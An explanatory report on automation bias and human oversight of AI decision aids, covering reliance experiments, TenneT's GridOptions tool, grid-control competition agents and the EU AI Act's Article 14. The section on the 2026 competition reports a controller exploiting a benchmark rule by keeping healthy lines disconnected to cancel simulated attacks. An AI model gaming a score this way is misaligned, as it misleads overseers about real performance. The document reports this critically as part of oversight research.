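People with no experience of AI may be especially easy to persuade this way. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their minds. Text explanations led participants with no AI experience to switch to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. Participants with AI experience did so 36.9% of the time with text explanations and 59.0% of the time with bar charts. A designer who tests explanations only on colleagues who work with AI could therefore choose the format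 that most misleads newcomers.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people screened innovations with help from a language model. Screeners whose mouse movements showed deeper engagement with the AI's advice to fail an idea on objective criteria overrode that advice more, especially when it came with a narrative. The paper interprets this as increased scrutiny.

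*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later paper, apparently on the same experiment, that reaches a gloomier conclusion. Recommendations alone improved the 228 evaluators' decisions. Adding narratives made the evaluators more compliant but no more accurate, and led them to reject more ideas that an expert panel thought should advance. Wright quotes the paper's claim that narratives "suppress productive overrides", meaning cases where a person correctly rejects bad advice.

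These findings can both be true. The mouse data compare screeners with each other, and someone who already doubts the advice will probably spend longer on it and then reject it. The later finding is about the average effect of giving everyone a narrative. That effect matters more to a designer, who can choose the display but not how suspicious the operator is.

### When two thirds of overrides are mistakes

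A display can also break a recommendation into parts. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time assessed each price using both photographs and technical details. Some participants saw only this overall verdict. Others also saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone, written explanations, or both.

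| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Overall, the participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. If they had rejected advice at random, three quarters of the rejected advice would have been correct, so they did only slightly better than chance. Pooling all the displays gives a $d'$ of about 0.3, compared with at least 1.6 for the dispatch students. Participants would have been right more often if they had always accepted the advice.

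Whether they should always have accepted the verdict depends on how much harm each kind of error did. For every 100 decisions, they rejected about 21 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones. The overrides were worth making overall if accepting a wrong verdict did more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Richer displays made people agree with the AI more often but only slightly improved how well they judged it. From the plainest display to the richest, sensitivity ($d'$) rose from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the response criterion ($c$) fell from −0.31 to −0.56. Harmful overrides dropped from 24 to 17 per 100 decisions, and missed overrides rose from 14 to 16. The richest display was therefore an improvement unless a missed override is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a harmful one, as is often the case in an emergency.

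Much of the change came from cases where the separate verdicts agreed. Seeing the agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80%, but cut rejection of wrong advice from 38% to 25%. Seeing conflicting verdicts had no effect on what people did. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its separate verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake. In the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, each battery's report made the other crews more confident in much the same way.

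In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people how much less reliable the system is in those cases. They haven't tested this approach, but it would at least avoid false reassurance, and it has the same purpose as an accurate confidence label.

### Who was really in a hurry

Most of these experiments gave people as long as they liked.

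| Experiment | Participants | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mastrianni and colleagues | clinicians | fixed limit, 30 seconds after the case report |
| Swaroop and colleagues | online volunteers | 60-second timer that people could overrun |
| Spillner and colleagues | online volunteers | no limit for each case |
| Marusich and colleagues | online volunteers | no limit |
| Mishra and colleagues | people who had bought or evaluated used cars | no limit, and a *minimum* of 20 seconds |

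The timer in the alien puzzles changed people's behaviour even though it kept counting into negative numbers after turning red at zero. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes, and people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. Operators who drill only for speed might likewise keep rushing when an emergency leaves them time to check.

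The findings on language models come from people who had time to read and think. A hurried operator might skip the text, and so be neither helped nor misled by it, or might read the first confident sentence and stop. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Twenty used novices rather than experts. The designs tested improved people's reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Given these mixed results, a designer can't assume that any popular remedy will work in a control room.

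### Evidence without a verdict

Instead of giving people a recommendation to agree with, a system could help them test their own ideas. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this *evaluative AI*. The system shows the evidence for and against each possibility the person is considering, and the person decides. For example, a trauma doctor who suspected internal bleeding would see which findings supported that and which didn't.

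The argument for offering evidence without a recommendation is partly psychological. People diagnosing a problem usually form a hypothesis and look for evidence about it, so this kind of support fits what they already do. They also keep responsibility for the answer, and they may learn more, which matters if automation erodes the skills they will need to override it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina on decisions about nutrition. People who got an AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than people with no AI, while people who got a recommendation after making their own decision did not.

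There is less evidence that it improves decisions. In the trauma experiment, organised evidence alone had no reliable benefit, but the test was weak. It covered only 204 decisions, half as many as the test of recommendations, and the confidence interval (0.79 to 1.98) ranged from a modest reduction in the odds of being right to a near doubling. The display was also only partly what Miller had in mind, since it summarised the patient's condition without arguing for and against each treatment. In Gegoff and colleagues' dispatch experiment, extra information improved choices only when people also had a recommendation.

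Evidence can mislead people too. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared three kinds of support in a task about houses: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and evidence for each possible answer. People who got a recommendation often checked it against the house's features and sometimes rejected it. People who got only an explanation tended to overlook it and judge by the features. People used the evidence most when the system set it out for each answer, but in some cases many of them followed it to the wrong conclusion, even though the system hadn't recommended an answer.

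People may even be less careful when they see evidence without a recommendation. The clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about biased recommendations, but most regarded the evidence display as objective, even though someone had decided which findings to include and highlight. The display also left out anything the team had not yet checked, so a short list of abnormalities could mean either a stable patient or an incomplete examination.

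Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing which findings are missing as well. A system might also estimate how long a brain scan would take, how likely it is to change the recommendation, and how much worse the patient could get in the meantime. That would help a doctor decide whether to wait, which neither a recommendation nor a summary of the evidence does.

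## AI assistants for grid operators and the European rule on human oversight

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has given operators in one of its control rooms a tool that works somewhat like evaluative AI. It shows several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the simulated effects of each, and the operator chooses one or none. Other researchers have built agents that run a simulated grid without human approval. The European Union's AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, which may include some of these tools.

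### Searching for a switching action

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to change their output (*redispatch*) or by changing the route the power takes. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two ways of changing the route. *Line switching* disconnects or reconnects a whole line. *Bus splitting* happens inside a substation, where lines and generators connect to metal bars called busbars. Separating the bars turns one junction into two, so the power divides differently among the lines.

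Switching costs almost nothing compared with redispatch, but there are far too many possible actions for a person to try them all. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a fairly small simulated grid with more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

The new tools search these possibilities, simulate the promising ones and present the best. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which operators get a ranked list of switching actions. The operators can simulate each one and see whether the grid would withstand the loss of another component.

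### GridOptions

TenneT's tool is called GridOptions. It covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid, and operators use it the evening before to plan the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how it finds its plans:

1. A fast approximation calculates the line loadings for each permitted arrangement of the substations throughout the day, with everything working and after the loss of any single component.
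2. The tool discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
3. It joins the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day, with different trade-offs between line loading and the amount of switching.
4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. The control room's usual simulation software recalculates these plans more accurately.

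A dashboard then shows each plan's highest line loading hour by hour and how many substations the operator would have to switch. In one example, the normal arrangement would have left the grid vulnerable to a single failure for several hours. Switching two substations in the morning removed nearly all the problem. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, though they left a detailed analysis for later.

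Running the full search every day would take too long and would give operators unfamiliar plans to study each evening. In its first deployment, the tool therefore tests a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast, and TenneT updates the list about once a month after going through the new plans with operators. Using a fixed list probably also makes bad advice easier to catch, since an operator who has seen a plan many times may notice when its predicted effect looks odd.

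The tool still depends on the forecast. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. During that time, the loading of one part of the grid rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared it would produce nothing but was producing 70 megawatts. The senior operator thought of two switching options, simulated both and rejected them. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the area unable to survive another failure, and arranged redispatch as a lasting fix. None of the control room's tools had suggested any of these actions.

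*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as an application of evaluative AI. It says this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but gives no measurements to support that. It also lists features the tool lacks, including a way for operators to enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. Since evaluative AI is meant to help people test their own ideas, GridOptions is only partly an example of it. GridOptions also doesn't show how uncertain its results are.

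GridOptions also leaves voltage out of the goals it uses to choose plans. In 2025, the Spanish operators reconnected lines for good reasons, but this raised the voltage, a side effect that a ranking by line loading wouldn't show. A review for NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that no tool of this kind yet handles line loading, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale. It also found that existing tools were still in test environments or provided limited support in control rooms, where their minimal user interfaces made them less effective.

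### Agents that act

RTE, the French grid operator, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019. Contestants submit agents that control a simulated grid in five-minute steps, and an agent fails if the grid can no longer meet demand. Many of the agents use reinforcement learning.

On a small grid with 14 substations, the problem is close to solved. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that plans by simulating sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. It kept the grid running for an average of 98.4% of a four-week period, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing.

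AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, supplied the 2026 challenge, which used a 118-junction grid and week-long scenarios. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. The controller chooses actions by optimisation and short simulations, and its designers found no detectable benefit from adding learned components.

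The controller's strategy also depends partly on a rule of the benchmark. The simulation attacks the grid by disconnecting lines, but cancels an attack if one of the target lines in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one line disconnected in each region. In a separate set of 764 scenarios, it completed 706 with this trick and 679 without it, so most of its success did not depend on this. On a real grid, disconnecting healthy lines this way would only remove spare capacity, so an operator would be right to override the controller even though the benchmark's score rewards the behavior.

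The same search methods can work in an agent that acts on its own or a tool that advises operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: the AI informs and suggests while a person carries out every action, the AI and the person share decisions and actions, or the AI takes control and people step in when something fails. GridOptions uses only the first arrangement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable and understandable before TenneT tries the other two.

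### Agents that ask for help

A person can't watch continuously for the few occasions when a mostly successful agent is about to fail. Marot and colleagues therefore designed the 2021 competition around agents that send the operator an alarm when they have little confidence in their actions.

Each alarm names one of three regions and uses up one unit of the operator's *attention budget*. The budget holds at most three units and recovers at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that starts with a full budget can raise about 13 alarms in a week. If the grid collapses $t$ minutes after an alarm, the alarm scores

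$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{|35-t|}{25}\right)$$

provided that $t$ is between 10 and 60. Naming the wrong region reduces the score by a third.

| What happens | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| The grid survives | 100 |
| Collapse, with an alarm 35 minutes before | 100 |
| Collapse, with an alarm 35 minutes before but for the wrong region | 67 |
| Collapse, with an alarm 20 minutes before | 40 |
| Collapse, with no alarm between 10 and 60 minutes before | −200 |

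The alarm score counts for 30% of the total score and the cost of operating the grid for 70%. With this weighting, a perfectly timed alarm before a collapse earns 90 points more than raising no alarm.

The only penalty for a false alarm is that it uses up part of the agent's attention budget. Agents still have to be selective, because 13 alarms at random times would cover only about 6% of the week. But a scenario ends at the first collapse, so most of the alarms from an agent that uses its whole budget will be false. A real operator who got a dozen false alarms a week might start to ignore them.

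Early warning gives operators more time to act. In this simulation, an overloaded line typically disconnects after about 15 minutes. Without a warning before the overload starts, an operator has to detect, diagnose and fix the problem within that time. A warning 35 minutes before a collapse may arrive before any line is overloaded. Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes to give operators time to study the problem properly. They gave no credit for alarms in the last ten minutes before a collapse, when a study would come too late.

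More time also lets operators use slower remedies. The operator whom Koster watched ruled out redispatch as an immediate fix because it requires lengthy communication with outside companies. With half an hour's notice, he might not have needed to leave part of the grid without a backup.

However, warnings can't be made arbitrarily early. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to predict which actions would keep the grid running about 3 to 17 hours later, but the models did only slightly better than guessing.

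No human took part in the 2021 simulations, and an alarm had no direct effect on the simulated grid. The alarm score therefore measures whether an agent can predict its own failure, but not whether a person could prevent it. That person would take over a problem the agent couldn't solve, perhaps after days with nothing to do, as Bainbridge warned.

### An illustration: ten minutes and three proposals

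The same advice can be easy or hard to check depending on how the assistant presents it. In this invented example, a line is carrying 118% of its rated load and will disconnect in ten minutes. An assistant has compared three remedies, but its model of the grid still includes Line 7, which went out of service 20 minutes ago. The operator can simulate any one action in two minutes with software that has the correct model.

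If the assistant gives a bare recommendation, the screen reads "Split Substation A." The operator can judge this from experience or simulate it. The simulation would show that it fails, and the operator would then have to think of alternatives. By the time the operator had simulated two of them, six minutes would have passed and four would remain.

**A ranked list with simulated consequences.** The top of the screen gives the line's present loading, according to the assistant's model, as 104%. Below it is a table:

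| Action | Line's loading afterwards | Highest loading if another line fails | Most of the power moves to | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split Substation A | 88% | 97% | Line 7 | 1 minute |
| 2. Split Substation B | 93% | 109% | Line 9 | 1 minute |
| 3. Reduce a wind farm's output | 96% | 99% | no single line | 6 minutes |

The operator can see that the model doesn't match the real grid by comparing 104% with the live reading of 118%, or by looking for Line 7 on the wall map. Either check takes seconds. It casts doubt on all three rows, because they come from the same model, so moving down to the second option would be a mistake. It makes more sense to simulate the wind farm reduction first, since it takes the longest to carry out. If the simulation confirms that it works, there is still time to do it, whereas after six minutes of simulations it would have been too late.

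The screen shows a **written rationale**: "Splitting Substation A is the safest choice. It moves power onto Line 7, which has plenty of room, and keeps the grid secure if another line fails. The other options are slower or leave less margin." This takes about nine seconds to read. The operator can check whether Line 7 is in service, but only because the text happens to mention it. "Plenty of room" gives the operator no number to compare with a meter, and the telltale 104% figure is missing.

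None of these formats would reveal a faulty meter or a maintenance crew working beside the switch. They also show only what an operator *could* check, and in the dispatch experiments, people often didn't check.

### Testing with wrong advice

No known published experiment has tested how grid operators respond to deliberately wrong advice from one of these assistants. Koster observed how operators work, but the tools gave no advice during the overload he described.

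The nearest comparison is *Beyond Recommendations*, a 2024 study of AI support for airline pilots deciding where to divert a flight. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred, but the airport was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who got a recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. With two other forms of AI support, four of eight and three of eight did so. The difference between six and one was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

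A similar test for GridOptions would be fairly simple. Researchers could give operators on a simulator several sound shortlists and one based on an outdated grid model, then count how often the operators rejected each kind.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

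- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An agent that acts on the grid is harder to override safely than a tool that only advises, because the grid keeps running when the agent stops. An agent halted halfway through a switching sequence could leave the lines in a worse arrangement than before. A safe halt would have to leave the grid stable long enough for a person to take over.

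Whether Article 14 covers a grid control system depends on the system's purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as *safety components* in managing the supply of electricity, meaning components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that switches lines to prevent a blackout would probably qualify. A planning tool is a less certain case, because its advice must pass an operator and a separate security check before it affects the grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which proposes AI agents to run grid studies, assumes that the Act requires human oversight. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that GridOptions still needs a full risk assessment as a first step.

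GridOptions might not count as AI under the Act, whose definition depends on whether a system *infers* how to produce its outputs, because its first version relies on exhaustive calculation and a standard shortest-path method. The 2026 competition controller might not count either, since it has no learned decision rule. An operator could rely too much on either system, whether or not it legally counts as AI.

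Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to high-risk uses such as grid control from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Grid companies can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text of the Act.

### Is awareness enough?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think the rule on automation bias is weak. Suppliers may treat it as a duty to put a warning in the manual. But automation bias also depends on workload, training and screen design, and a person who knows about the bias can still be too busy to check. Skitka's experiment partly supports this criticism, because teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

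The Act also places the duty on the supplier, although the company using the system decides how many people are on shift and how much other work they have. That company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this part of the Act doesn't mention automation bias.

Enforcement is difficult because one bad decision rarely proves bias. An operator who accepted wrong advice may have checked it properly and been unlucky. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as how quickly the operator approved each recommendation. In some fields, such as hiring, people may not agree on what the right decision was. Grid decisions are easier to judge because engineers can often simulate what would have happened if the operator had refused the advice.

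The law also lets a supplier judge for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human decision. Article 14 then doesn't apply, even though a tool that supports decisions can cause automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also reply to their own criticism. Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, so a supplier that only issues a warning hasn't complied if the warning doesn't work. They argue that the duties of the company using the system should be read the same way. The vague wording may reflect unsettled science, and the technical standards that accompany the Act could refer to current research and change with it. A stricter rule might also encourage designs that make people reject too much good advice, which on a grid would mean more harmful overrides.

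This reply is convincing only if someone measures whether the oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best standard, but they doubt that regulators would demand such expensive tests for every high-risk system. Cost is a weaker objection for power grids, because a few large companies would use each tool and one missed override could black out a country.
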